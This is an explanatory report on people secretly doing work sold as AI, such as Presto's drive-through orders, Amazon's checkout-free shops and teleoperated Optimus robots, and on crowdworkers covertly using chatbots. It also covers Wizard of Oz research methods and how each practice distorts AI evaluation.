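# Humans passing off their work as AI output, and what that does to evaluation

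## What does it mean to pass off human work as AI, or AI work as human?

Some of what companies and individuals present as artificial intelligence is done by people behind the scenes. A person may type a supposed chatbot's replies, steer a robot from another city, or write text that a program is meant to have generated. People also pass off AI work as their own, as when a university or an AI company pays them for their writing or judgement and some of them paste in a chatbot's answer. Both practices cause trouble for anyone who tests AI systems, because a test score is informative only when the tester knows who or what did the work.

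Reverse impersonation means presenting a person's work as the output of an AI system. A comedy special released in early 2024 supposedly used a program trained on the late George Carlin's routines to simulate his humour. After Carlin's estate threatened to sue, one of the creators admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*.

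Covert AI use means handing in AI output as one's own work when the client asked for human work. It is a particular problem among crowdworkers, who are paid by the task on online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported answers they believed came from a language model.

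### What an evaluation needs

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model receives a description of each problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write the fix.

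A system's output is what the model returns. Scoring it requires a reference label, which is an answer, usually human-made, that counts as correct. The label for a photograph may be the single word "dog". In SWE-bench Verified, the reference is the programmer's original fix, called the gold patch, and tests that came with that fix decide whether the model's version passes. Many evaluations now use a second language model as the grader, but the International Network advises evaluators to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample, so human answers are still needed.

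A score of 10% on a test is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators usually compare it with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for models that work with images and finds that only 49 give a human baseline. Of those 49, one states a time limit and one states the screen resolution. The audit did not record whether participants could use AI tools, the detail that matters most for covert AI use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part and to report important differences between the human test and the AI one.

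Human feedback consists of people's ratings, comparisons and corrections of model outputs. Developers use it to grade finished models and to train new ones, often through a reward model, which learns from the feedback to predict which outputs people prefer.

Much of this human material comes from the same pool of crowdworkers. Among the 100 experienced researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 58 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs, 45 to annotate data for analysis and 38 to train machine-learning models.

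| What the evaluator needs | Effect of reverse impersonation | Effect of covert AI use |
|---|---|---|
| System's output | The score measures a person, or a person and a machine together | None |
| Reference labels | None | Part of the answer key comes from a model |
| Human baseline | The baseline stands, but the comparison sets people against people | The baseline measures people with AI help |
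| Human feedback | Raters judge a person's answer as if it were the system's | A model's preferences replace those of people |

The two practices also differ in who knows about the deception. In reverse impersonation, the party that supplies the system usually knows that a person is secretly involved, and the evaluator does not. With covert AI use, the developer may not know, so an honest laboratory can publish a wrong number.

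### The chess automaton and Turing's remark

People passed off human work as a machine's long before computers existed. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court of Empress Maria Theresa a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes that appeared to play chess by clockwork. The figure sat at a cabinet with a chessboard on top, and a chess master inside the cabinet worked its arm with levers. The board was thin enough for magnets in the pieces to move other magnets hanging below it, so the player could follow the game by candlelight.

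Before each game, Kempelen opened the machine's doors and drawers to show the gears, and he invited spectators to bring magnets up to the cabinet. But he chose the order in which the doors opened, and the hidden player slid on a moving seat from one side to the other while dummy machinery moved into the space left behind. The automaton was exhibited, with interruptions, for 84 years and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. Many people suspected a hoax, but the first full account of the mechanism came out only in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

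One of the sceptics was Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a true chess machine would play perfectly, and that this one made mistakes. He was right that a person was involved, though much of the rest of his explanation was wrong. Alan Turing reasoned similarly in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposes the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to work out which is which. Turing considered the complaint that the game is unfair to the machine, because a man who tried to pass as a machine would do very badly: "He would be given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic." A sample exchange in the paper shows both faults. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds the reply is 105621, which is 100 too low.

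Poe and Turing both assumed that machines don't make mistakes. Language models do, and they can take a while to answer, so a slow or wrong reply is no longer evidence of a person. Turing also imagined a man working without help. Someone with a calculator would get the sum right, and a person behind a service that answers by email has hours to reply without seeming slow.

Turing was mainly interested in machines that pass as people, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models have done so. People who study language models or talk to chatbots every day were about as good as everyone else at telling humans from machines. That experiment used live conversation, and a written answer to a survey question may offer even fewer clues to covert AI use.

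### Three jobs people do behind AI systems

Hidden labour in AI includes much more than people posing as machines. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) sorts the jobs that platform workers do for AI into preparation, verification and impersonation. It draws on a questionnaire answered by 908 workers on a French platform and on interviews with workers and companies.

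Preparation supplies the data a model learns from. Workers record themselves asking a voice assistant about the weather in five different ways, or circle the tomatoes in photographs of salads. They often don't know what the work is for, and one worker who circled tomatoes could make no sense of the task.

Verification happens once a product is on the market. One transcriber the researchers interviewed spent six months listening to clips from a virtual assistant, most of them 3 to 15 seconds long, and correcting errors in the assistant's transcripts.

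In impersonation, people do all or part of the job that customers attribute to the algorithm. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sells an email assistant for scheduling meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm, then used the patterns they had noticed to build one. The company says that the software later handled about 80% of the work correctly, people corrected the rest, and a human operator approved each reply before it went out.

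Tubaro and colleagues count that final approval as verification, but they accept that the line between verification and impersonation blurs when people correct errors in real time. Evaluators can distinguish the two by when the correction happens. A transcriber who corrects transcripts of last month's recordings improves the next version of the assistant without changing the current version's score. An operator who repairs a reply before the customer reads it changes the output being evaluated, whatever their job title. Covert AI use mostly enters through preparation and verification, because those jobs produce labels and feedback.

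### Why companies and workers do it

Tubaro and colleagues put cost first in explaining why companies pass off human work as AI. Machine learning needs good data as well as expensive hardware and engineers. At the time, labelling every pixel of an image cost a few dollars, compared with one or two cents for putting the image in a category. A young company under pressure could find it cheaper to cut the job into small pieces and send them to low-paid workers abroad. One former intern described a start-up that promised wealthy travellers recommendations based on their social media, but outsourced the whole process to Madagascar and used no machine learning. A Paris founder, talking about his competitors, complained that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". Because he was describing other companies and the start-up story rests on one intern's word, these interviews show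 that the practice existed but not how common it was.

Investors pay more for automation than for staff, which gives start-ups another reason to present human work as AI. Scientific American cites Bloomberg's reporting that venture capital may have encouraged start-ups to describe ordinary work as advanced technology. In the same article, Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says that some firms release products before they work and treat the people behind them as a temporary measure.

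Hidden workers can also help the software itself. Each request they handle is a potential training example, as at Julie Desk, and they can take over when the software gets stuck. Google's telephone booking assistant Duplex used people in both ways, and they placed as many as a quarter of its calls in May 2019.

Crowdworkers have a simpler reason to pass off AI work as their own, since they are paid by the task. Suppose a writing task pays $1.50. A worker who spends ten minutes on it makes $9 an hour, while one who gets the text from a chatbot in two minutes makes $45. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) reported that 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers surveyed earned their main income on the platform, compared with 14.7% of those on Prolific. The survey suggests a motive, but it predates ChatGPT and so can't show how many workers act on it. Some may use a chatbot for other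 reasons, such as correcting their grammar when writing in a second language.

In 2020, Tubaro and colleagues reasonably expected people to keep impersonating AI for as long as they could do some tasks more cheaply. AI has since become much cheaper relative to people for written work, which weakens one reason for hiding people behind a text product and strengthens crowdworkers' reason for hiding their use of AI.

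### Cases that look similar

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims that a product uses AI, and it can happen without hidden workers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had told clients they used AI in ways they did not. The firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000 in penalties. According to the trade publication PLANADVISER, Delphia began collecting data in 2019 but never applied it to any AI. Nobody was secretly doing the work instead. A test of such a product would measure ordinary software, whereas a product secretly run by skilled people can pass a demanding test.

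In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence that about 60% of them used AI in line with what they offered. Newspapers reported that the other 40% did not use AI, a claim that is often repeated. That 40% could include firms that secretly relied on human workers, firms that used ordinary software, and perhaps firms that had published too little for anyone to judge.

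Disclosed human help is a different case. Amazon named Mechanical Turk after Kempelen's automaton, sold it as "artificial artificial intelligence", and has always been open about the people involved. A programmer's software sends out a request, a worker answers it, and the software receives the answer much as it would from an algorithm. The programmer knows that a person did the work, but the customer using the finished app may not. Harvard Business Review's *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* describes services that companies advertise as AI-driven while crowdworkers answer the queries. Researchers who run Wizard of Oz experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer system, also deceive their participants, but they tell the readers of the study.

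Openness also matters when workers use AI. Nine of the 155 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the questionnaire. The instructions had not told them to avoid it, and they reported it themselves, so their AI use was not covert.

A model that repeats a human solution it has memorised is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified problems, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human-written fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to recite parts of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. A person did the original work, but the model did produce the text, and no one is passing off their own work as its output.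 An evaluator who confirmed that no human had touched the answers would still get an inflated score, and would need to test the model on problems it had never seen.

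## When is a hidden human operator a sound research method?

A hidden human operator is a good way to find out how people would behave towards a machine that nobody has built yet. Studies that do this are called Wizard of Oz experiments, after L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. The method is unsound for testing what a machine can do.

### How an experiment runs

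Researchers start with what the participant will see or hear. *PAPEL* (2026) describes an assistant for helping parents teach preschool children English through play. To find out what the assistant should do, the researchers had a person answer the parents' questions through a voice changer, with a short pause before each reply to mimic an AI. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), designers shared their screens over a video call, and the operator sent computer-generated speech into the call.

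The operator also needs rules. The operator in *PAPEL* spoke only when a parent asked something and relied mainly on materials chosen beforehand. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, the operator only played messages recorded in a robotic voice, in an order the researchers had fixed.

The participants also have to believe that the system is automatic. In the moral decisions experiment, the researchers told participants that an autonomous AI was working on the same problems. A careful team checks afterwards whether people believed it. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) asked people who had talked to a robot whether they thought a human could have been controlling it.

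During the session, the researchers record both sides of the exchange. Miniota and colleagues filmed the user and the robot, which later let them measure how long the robot took to reply. Finally, the researchers debrief the participants, explaining that a person was behind the system. Miniota and colleagues also let participants meet the operator.

### Kelley's calendar program

The technique is older than its name. Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, mention a 1971 test of an airline ticket machine in which a human operator secretly communicated with the booking system. J. F. Kelley, in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), called the technique the "OZ paradigm" and used it to develop CAL, a program that let people with little computer experience manage their appointments by typing ordinary English.

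Kelley interviewed 23 professionals about their calendars and wrote the functions that stored and searched appointments. He had no language software yet, so in the first sessions he interpreted the participants' messages himself from another room. He then used those messages to write a first version of the software. Fifteen people tried it while Kelley watched a copy of each person's screen and stepped in when the program failed. After each session he added the words and phrases it had missed. The first participant contributed 55 words to the dictionary and the second 22, and after about ten sessions there was little left to add.

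Kelley told the participants only that he would be next door, watching the printout. None of them seriously doubted that the computer was working alone, even when he made spelling mistakes.

In the last step, six new people used CAL with no help from Kelley and stored 87 appointments. The program got three wrong without anyone correcting it, for a success rate of 97%. Kelley's stricter count also included two errors that the user noticed and fixed, two appointments that the program gave up on, and five misunderstandings that it cleared up by asking questions. That makes 12 failures and a success rate of 86%.

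### The listening typewriter

Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1983, as *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*. They wanted to know whether people could write letters by dictating to a machine that turned speech into text. Speech recognition was not good enough to test this, so a typist in the next room typed what the participant said, and the text appeared on the participant's screen.

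The researchers could control how capable this imaginary machine was. Some participants had to pause between words, while others spoke normally. The vocabulary was 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited, and the system replaced any word outside it with a row of Xs. Some versions were at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. Gould and colleagues also concluded that a machine requiring pauses between words might be useful if its vocabulary was large. This mattered to engineers because separate words are easier to recognise than continuous speech.

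The typist was a problem, though, because nobody can type on an ordinary keyboard as fast as people talk. Murray, Arnott and colleagues, in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (1990), repeated the experiment with an operator using machine shorthand, who could follow up to 200 words a minute with about 95% accuracy. They expected participants to write faster, but they produced only 7.9 words of finished text a minute, fewer than Gould's had. Only 38% of the words they spoke ended up in the document. Murray and colleagues suspected the crude editing commands, which seemed to make people dictate a word or two at a time to avoid corrections.

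When the researchers told a second group to ignore errors, the rate rose to 10.9 words a minute, close to the rate of Gould's inexperienced dictators. Handwriting was still faster, at 17.9. After several more experiments, they concluded that typewriters controlled only by speech were slow, and that people would probably accept them only where they needed their hands free. The two teams simulated much the same machine but formed different impressions of it. Gould tested office workers while Murray tested students, and the editing tools differed in later experiments. Results like these apply to one simulation and the people who tried it, and another team's version may produce different results.

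### What the method can and cannot show

Gould's experiment supports the claim that if a machine could recognise this many words, people could write letters with it about as well as by hand. It doesn't show whether anyone could build such a machine, or how often a real one would misrecognise a word. The operator can't easily imitate those errors, because people and programs make different mistakes.

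When a simulation goes well, it's easy to mistake the operator's abilities for the system's. Pettersson and Wik recount a 1975 study in which a researcher named Malhotra let people question a supposedly perfect English-language management system and wrote the answers himself. Few of them realised he was doing so, and many were extremely impressed by the range of things the system could do. The study was good evidence of how people phrase such requests, but not of what a computer could do with them.

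Language models have removed one reason for using a hidden operator, because researchers can now give people a working assistant. The moral decisions experiment shows why some researchers still prefer an operator. Its recorded messages gave the researchers exact control over what the "AI" said and when, whereas a real model might word its advice differently for each participant. However, the experiment measured only how people respond to those particular sentences when they believe an AI produced them, and a real model might say something else.

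*PAPEL* used the method more traditionally, to learn what parents would ask for. Parents valued help with vocabulary and with the steps of a game, and both parents and children copied the assistant's phrases. These findings are useful to a designer, but they don't show that a language model would choose phrases as suitable for a small child as the operator's.

### How the operator affects the results

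People judge the imaginary system partly by how well its operator performs, and the operator's equipment can affect that performance. Miniota and colleagues had five operators control a robot head in conversations about ethical dilemmas. Each of 25 users had three five-minute conversations with it, and the operator used a different interface each time. With the simplest, the operator saw video and an automatic transcript and clicked on prewritten lines. The second added live sound from the user. The third was a virtual-reality headset, which let the operator speak freely in their own voice while the robot copied their facial expressions.

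Users rated how humanlike, likeable and intelligent the robot seemed, among other things. Its average score was 2.78 out of 5 with the simplest interface, 3.29 with live sound and 3.83 with the headset. Its average pause before replying fell from 6.7 seconds to 2.7 and then 2.3. The first two interfaces gave the robot the same script and a synthetic voice, so the half-point difference between them came from letting the operator hear the user. A researcher who had tried only the simplest interface might have concluded that people don't much like talking to robots. The headset's score is harder to interpret, because 42% of users suspected a human was controlling the robot, and more than half of them mentioned the voice.

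Operators also understand far more than a program would. Pettersson and Wik describe an operator who began chatting with a participant in too human a way. Researchers can prevent this by limiting what the operator perceives as well as what they can say. In a later session of the same project, the operator could not see or hear the test room and had only the participant's mouse movements to respond to.

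*Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% restricted what the operator could make the robot do or say, but only 11% restricted what the operator could recognise. Most of these robots therefore had a limited set of responses but relied on a human's understanding of the person in front of them.

Then there are plain mistakes, which become more likely as the operator gets tired. One experienced operator told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage about three sessions a day. Only 3.7% of the experiments in Riek's review reported measuring operator error, which is two out of 54, and 5.4% reported training the operator beforehand. The others may have had few errors, but a reader has no way to tell. Riek therefore proposed a set of questions that every such paper should answer, including these:

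| What can distort the result | What Riek asks researchers to report |
|---|---|
| The operator's speed and choice of replies | Which parts of the robot the operator controlled, and how the researchers kept the operator's output consistent |
| The operator's understanding | What the operator had to recognise, and how the researchers controlled for it |
| Mistakes | How the researchers dealt with accidental and deliberate errors, and how much training the operator had |
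| The operator's expectations | Whether the operator knew the hypothesis |
| The participant's doubts | Whether the simulation convinced the participant |

*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) presents its set-up in a table that follows Riek's guidelines. The entry on operator error records that the researchers repeated experiments in the hands-on study. The table also shows that the experimenter was the operator, so readers can tell that the person moving the robot probably knew what the team hoped to find.

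Reporting doesn't remove the variation between operators. Pettersson and Wik cite a study whose operators had different styles despite receiving the same training and instructions. They advise anyone who can't tolerate such differences to program a prototype instead.

### Is it acceptable to deceive participants?

The main argument for deception is that people may talk differently when they know a person is listening. Testing an existing system instead doesn't solve the problem, because people adapt to its limits and don't reveal what they would have asked of a better one. The harm also seems small in most cases. Kelley found that participants readily accepted the deception, and Pettersson and Wik report another team whose participants showed no resentment when they learned the truth. Pettersson and Wik also describe a game that children controlled with their bodies. The operator understood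 the movements better than a working prototype would have, which spared the children embarrassment.

The strongest objection is about consent. Someone may tell a machine things they would keep from a stranger, and a debriefing comes too late to change that. Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues (*Questioning Wizard of Oz*, 2022) add that some participants never learn about the operator. They also point to the scientific objection that talking to a person through a robot may not show how people talk to real robots.

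Nasir and colleagues tested whether the deception is necessary. They had 29 adults play the board game Connect 4 with advice from a robot, which a person always controlled. The robot told some participants that it had a human operator, told others that it was fully autonomous, and told the rest nothing about who controlled it. The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found the robot. But when it asked participants to prove they were human, those who had been told it was autonomous made more effort than those who had been told it had an operator.

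These results are weak evidence that researchers can do without deception. Each group had only 9 to 11 people, so the study could easily have missed real differences. And of the 11 participants who heard from the robot that a human was controlling it, only three thought so at the end. Murray and colleagues did find a difference in their first experiment, where the half of participants who were told about the hidden operator rated the typewriter higher.

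Deception isn't always needed. In a 1993 study that Pettersson and Wik describe, participants knew that a person was playing a software agent called Turvy, and they still spoke to Turvy more curtly than to the researcher beside them. A reasonable rule is to tell participants about the operator unless the research question depends on their not knowing, as it did in the moral decisions experiment.

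Researchers who deceive participants can give them a choice afterwards. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) told 20 adults that the animated characters they were about to meet were autonomous, and after the interviews let them withdraw permission to use their data.

Consent and debriefing are harder to arrange in the street. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), two hidden operators ran a robot that got stuck and sought help from passers-by. The researchers interviewed people who had helped, but people cannot consent to a study they don't know they are in, and those who walk on may never learn about the operators.

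Studies with children need even more care. *The wizard and I* (2022) raises the concern that secretly operating a robot encourages children to see it as a social and moral being. Pettersson and Wik worry that a child who talks to an operator with full human understanding will form a lasting false idea of what computers can do. Telling the parents about the operator doesn't correct the child's impression.

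### What separates the method from fraud

Companies have used the same technique on customers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. In research, it is legitimate when the researchers debrief participants and tell readers what the operator did.

The robot-arm study shows why that account matters. The researchers filmed the arm doing tasks under the experimenter's control and used the video in an online survey of 34 people. Alongside a paper that explains the set-up, the video illustrates a proposed system. If a company posted the unaltered video as a demonstration of an autonomous arm, that would be reverse impersonation.

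Researchers also must not use sessions with an operator as evidence of what the machine can do. Kelley could have reported a high success rate from the 15 development sessions, since he was there to step in when the program failed. The success rates he published, 86% to 97%, came from the six people who used CAL after he had stopped helping.

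## Which AI products turned out to depend on hidden people?

Several companies have sold or demonstrated AI products in which people quietly did much of the work. In the best-documented case, an early version of an "AI" drive-through system, workers abroad entered every order that customers spoke. People also did some of the work behind Amazon's checkout-free shops, though Amazon disputes how much. A widely repeated story that 700 engineers posed as an AI at the start-up Builder.ai was wrong.

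The evidence also varies in strength. Regulators' documents and companies' official filings deserve the most weight, because regulators can quote a company's internal messages and a company that misleads investors in its filings breaks the law. Court records can be just as detailed, although an indictment contains only what prosecutors allege. The next section covers a case with such a record, the shopping app Nate. Press reports depend on their sources, who are often anonymous, and a company that denies a report has money at stake. Workers know what they did, but they may not know what the company told its customers.

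### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, sold a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. According to the SEC order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company falsely claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the system eliminated human order taking.

Presto's software turned the customer's speech into text, which appeared on the screen of a worker, usually in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order into the restaurant's system, and software read the confirmation back to the customer. This first version, which Presto introduced in September 2022, couldn't process any order without a worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a better version that could complete some orders alone, but workers entered about 70% of orders for the rest of that year.

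Presto reported to investors "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Both rates counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed in by a worker in the Philippines counted as automated if nobody at the restaurant had to step in. The automation rate, the share of tasks a system completes with no human intervention, was 0% for the first version and no more than about 30% for the test version.

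The restaurants of Presto's largest customer used technology from a different company, Hi Auto, which also supplied the figures for them. Presto didn't check those figures, and it let investors think the technology was its own.

Some Presto executives saw the problem. In January 2022 one wrote that the system could reach 95% accuracy or more with human help. In October 2022 another warned colleagues not to talk to customers about an "automation rate", because the phrase implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 a third complained that Presto was giving investors accuracy figures without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

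Presto disclosed its reliance on human workers in stages, after it learned of the investigation. In August 2023 it still claimed to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. In October it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders, and in November that more than 70% of orders needed them. A month later it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others. Presto also admitted that, on average, only 85% of orders were completed without help from restaurant staff, so the 95% claim was wrong even under its narrow definition of intervention, which left out the off-site workers.

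The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but didn't fine it, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. By then Nasdaq had delisted its shares. Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets at auction in December 2024 and kept the business going as a private company.

This is strong evidence, because the SEC's account draws on internal messages and agrees with Presto's later filings. It doesn't establish that anyone intended fraud, since the SEC applied a rule against misleading investors that can be broken through negligence.

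### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers pick up goods and leave without checking out. Cameras and shelf sensors record who takes what, and software works out the bill. In May 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions.

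An anonymous source who had worked on the technology said it needed up to 700 human reviews for every 1,000 transactions, according to Scientific American. Retail Insight Network quotes Theo Wayt, the original reporter, as saying that Amazon's internal target was between 20 and 50.

Few people paid attention until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. A Gizmodo sentence about 1,000 people in India watching and labelling videos then went viral, and some readers concluded that workers were following shoppers live and ringing up their purchases. Wayt, in The Information, called the episode an example of how online media spread and distort information. The original story had described a common way of training AI and some checking of sales.

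Amazon disputed both versions. Amazon (2024) said that the software produced receipts automatically and that staff did not watch live video to produce them. Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of the product, told Axios (*Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out*, 2024) that the team in India had "way less than 1,000" people. He said they watched some videos afterwards to train the software and helped check receipts in a small percentage of cases.

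Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave the fullest reply in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Kumar said the software estimates its confidence about each event, such as a shopper taking a particular product. If its confidence is too low, a person may check the video before the customer gets a receipt. People also review a sample of close calls to find out what made them difficult for the software. Kumar said people checked only a small share of receipts but wouldn't give the figure.

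Kumar said 700 reviews "sounds high", but he agreed that staff had labelled a significant portion of the early transactions in large stores. He said they did this after the sale to train the software.

Both accounts could be roughly right. Amazon may have reviewed most sales in 2022, when it was adapting the system to full-sized supermarkets, and far fewer two years later. The 700 reviews per 1,000 sales may also combine training work with checks on receipts. The two kinds of work affect a test of the system differently, because a worker who labels last week's videos improves the next version, while one who corrects a bill before the customer sees it hides the current version's mistake. People may also have looked at fewer than 70% of the sales, since 100 big weekly shops that each needed seven reviews would account for all 700.

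Amazon confirmed that it used human reviewers. The 700 figure comes from one anonymous source, and Amazon hasn't published the actual number.

People also disagree about why Amazon took the system out of its supermarkets. Retail Insight Network blames the amount of labelling. Kumar told Del Rey that shoppers on long trips want to see a running total, which Amazon's smart carts display, and that the carts cost less. An Amazon spokesman added that the supermarkets were changing their layouts and products, which would have meant retraining Just Walk Out. Some of that retraining would presumably have needed more human labelling, so the two explanations overlap.

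In January 2026 Amazon announced that it was closing all its Fresh and Go shops. *Amazon Fresh grocery stores closing, including 2 on LI* (Parrish, 2026) describes this as a retreat from an expensive strategy of running physical grocery stores. That doesn't show how well the software worked.

### Facebook's M and other assistants

Facebook was more open about the people behind M, an assistant in its Messenger app that could book flights, order flowers and argue with a cable company. According to Quartz, Facebook said when it announced M in August 2015 that people supervised the assistant. Only about 2,000 people in California ever had access.

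The software behind Facebook's M drafted a reply to each message, and a contractor sent the draft if it made sense or wrote a new reply if it didn't, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. The software was supposed to learn from both decisions. Because a person approved or wrote every reply, M's automation rate was zero on a strict definition. The share of drafts that contractors rewrote is more interesting, but Facebook's public descriptions of M didn't include it.

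The contractors clearly did some things that the software couldn't, such as drawing pictures when users asked for them. One of the project's leaders said so openly, and thought that the software might learn to draw from a few hundred examples. But users who asked M what they were talking to got the reply "I'm AI, but humans train me", which suggests that people trained the software in the background and gives no hint that a person might have written the message or drawn the picture.

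David Marcus, who ran Messenger, strongly denied in November 2015 that Facebook's assistant M was a person pretending to be a machine. He said the software could take a user through most of a flower order, which it couldn't do six weeks earlier, although trainers still checked its suggestions. He also said he thought Facebook had a good chance of offering M to everyone. Instead, Facebook closed M in January 2018, after contractors had spent more than two years answering requests around the clock. Facebook said it had launched the project to learn what people wanted from an assistant, and it kept a much simpler feature that suggests replies and actions in conversations.

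If Facebook's account is accurate, its assistant M was a large Wizard of Oz experiment with partial disclosure. Most of the evidence comes from the company and its managers, who were frank about the approval process but had an interest in being optimistic about the software.

Other companies were less open. CamFind, a phone app, identified whatever the user pointed the camera at. In 2015 it mostly relied on contract workers in the Philippines, who quickly typed what they saw. A CamFind press release that year praised the company's "deep learning technology" and didn't mention the workers. The co-founder later confirmed their role to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Much 'Artificial Intelligence' Is Still People Behind a Screen*. This is good evidence because a founder gains little by admitting it, but "mostly" is vague.

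According to Scientific American, Bloomberg reported in 2016 that X.ai, a start-up with an automated assistant for scheduling meetings, had people review almost all incoming emails. (X.ai is unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI.) Reading an email is a smaller contribution than writing the reply, so the report shows that people were heavily involved but not how well the software would have worked alone.

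### The Carlin special and the chat workers

The George Carlin comedy special was presented as AI-generated, but one of its creators admitted that a person wrote the jokes, so anyone who watched it to find out whether AI could be funny was judging a human writer.

The admission is fairly convincing, since it destroyed the show's main selling point. But it came under threat of a lawsuit from Carlin's estate, and the special's creators had some incentive to play down any use of AI, because a program trained on his routines may have been harder to defend in court than jokes written by a person. Only drafts or other working records could show how much of the material, if any, came from a program.

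The claim that workers in Kenya pose as AI companions has weaker support. A late 2025 article on the political site Daily Kos says that some AI girlfriends could really be men in Kenya texting with users. It quotes a worker who says agencies hire people to play invented characters, often romantic or sexual, in chats with paying customers. The workers must meet message quotas and never reveal who they are.

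That is first-hand testimony about a deceptive job, but the quoted passage doesn't mention AI. The worker says customers believe they are forming "genuine connections", which seems to describe people who think the invented character is a real person, though customers could also believe that about a chatbot. If they do think the character is real, a human is impersonating another human, and the chats have no bearing on what AI can do. Evidence that a particular app advertised its characters as AI while workers typed the replies would make the case much stronger.

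### Robots and driverless cars

At a Tesla event in October 2024, half a dozen humanoid Optimus robots walked through the crowd, chatted with guests, played rock-paper-scissors and poured drinks. Elon Musk predicted that Optimus would be "the biggest product ever". According to a Fortune report quoted by Daily Kos, people in special suits were operating the robots remotely and speaking for them.

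Some guests worked this out, but others were fooled. The demonstration showed that the robots' hardware could serve a drink under human control. It was poor evidence that their software could hold a conversation or decide which cup to fill.

In December 2025 a video showed an Optimus robot falling backwards at another demonstration. Just before the fall it raised its hands as if taking off a headset, which Daily Kos took as a sign that it was copying an operator removing one. That inference is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the reporting on the 2024 event.

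Remote operators control robots like these continuously. Companies that run driverless taxis say their remote staff mostly give occasional advice instead. Both are forms of remote operation, but they have very different implications for what the machine can do on its own.

| | Continuous control | Occasional advice |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Steers or moves the machine from moment to moment | Answers a question or suggests a way forward when the software needs help |
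| Number of machines one person can handle | Usually one | Many, if requests are rare |
| If the connection fails | The machine has to stop, and a walking robot may fall | The machine can carry on until it next needs help |
| What a successful demonstration shows | The operator's skill and the quality of the hardware | The software's ability, with some help that the tester needs to count |

If a company that sells a housework robot tells buyers that a remote worker may take over, it isn't deceiving them. But a video of the robot folding shirts under that worker's control still doesn't show that the robot can fold shirts alone.

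Delay is a much bigger problem for continuous control. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 13 metres a second, so if the picture and the steering command together take half a second to arrive, the car moves nearly 7 metres before it responds. A stationary car waiting for advice loses only half a second.

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US, says its remote staff only advise the cars and don't watch them for trouble. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation and can reject the suggestion it gets, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Interaksyon, which carried the same Reuters story, adds that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

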